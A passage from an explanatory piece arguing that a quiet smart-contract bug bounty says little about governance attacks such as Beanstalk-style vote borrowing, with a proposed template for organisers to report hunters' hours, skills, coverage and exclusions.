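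| Compound, 2024 | Gathered enough votes to win on a low turnout | 499,000 tokens, later cancelled | Probably not |

At Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where money came from, the attacker presented the proposal as identical to an earlier one. Beanstalk's founders similarly mistook a theft for a duplicate donation. At Compound, only 57 of the roughly 290,000 addresses that held the token voted. A bounty hunter studying the contracts on a fork, a test copy of the blockchain, would have no reason to notice that people mistake new proposals for familiar ones or that few token holders vote.

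By contrast, the flaw that a hunter found in Lido's rage quit was a coding mistake, and nobody is known to have exploited it. A bounty programme that works removes flaws before thieves can use them, so the flaws it finds should be missing from a list of thefts. Their absence therefore doesn't show that bounties find the wrong things. The four cases are also examples that Dotcom chose because they were instructive, not a random sample. But they do show that when people paid to read code report nothing, an organiser can't infer much about vote-buying or inattentive voters.

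### What to publish when nothing turns up

A quiet programme is worth much more to outsiders if the organiser describes the search. For an imaginary test of a voting contract, a useful report might read:

| Item | What the organiser reports |
|---|---|
| Hours | 14 hunters logged 1,150 hours, including nine hunters who found nothing |
| Skills | Five had found governance flaws before, and none specialised in cryptography |
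| Access | Full source code, the specification and a local fork, but no contact with staff |
| Coverage | At least two people read each of the 12 contracts, nobody examined the website, and hunters found eight of ten planted flaws |
| Exclusions | Bribery, bought or borrowed votes, and stolen keys |

A reader can see at once that this silence is decent evidence about the contracts and none at all about a Beanstalk-style attack.

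Hours and coverage are the hardest to collect, because hunters who find nothing usually leave without telling anyone. An organiser could pay each invited hunter a small fee for a log of what they examined and which attacks failed. The organiser of an open programme can at least publish the number of reports received. Beanstalk's *Bug Reports* used to list both valid and rejected reports, but stopped listing rejected ones because there were too many automated submissions. A running total would keep some of that information with little work.

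The report should also give the version of the code and the conditions at the time of the search. In the week before the Beanstalk theft, people moved much more money into the exchange pools, and the founders said this let the attacker obtain 67% of the votes. An organiser should repeat the search, or at least withdraw the earlier assurance, when the amount someone could borrow or buy changes sharply, even if the code is the same.
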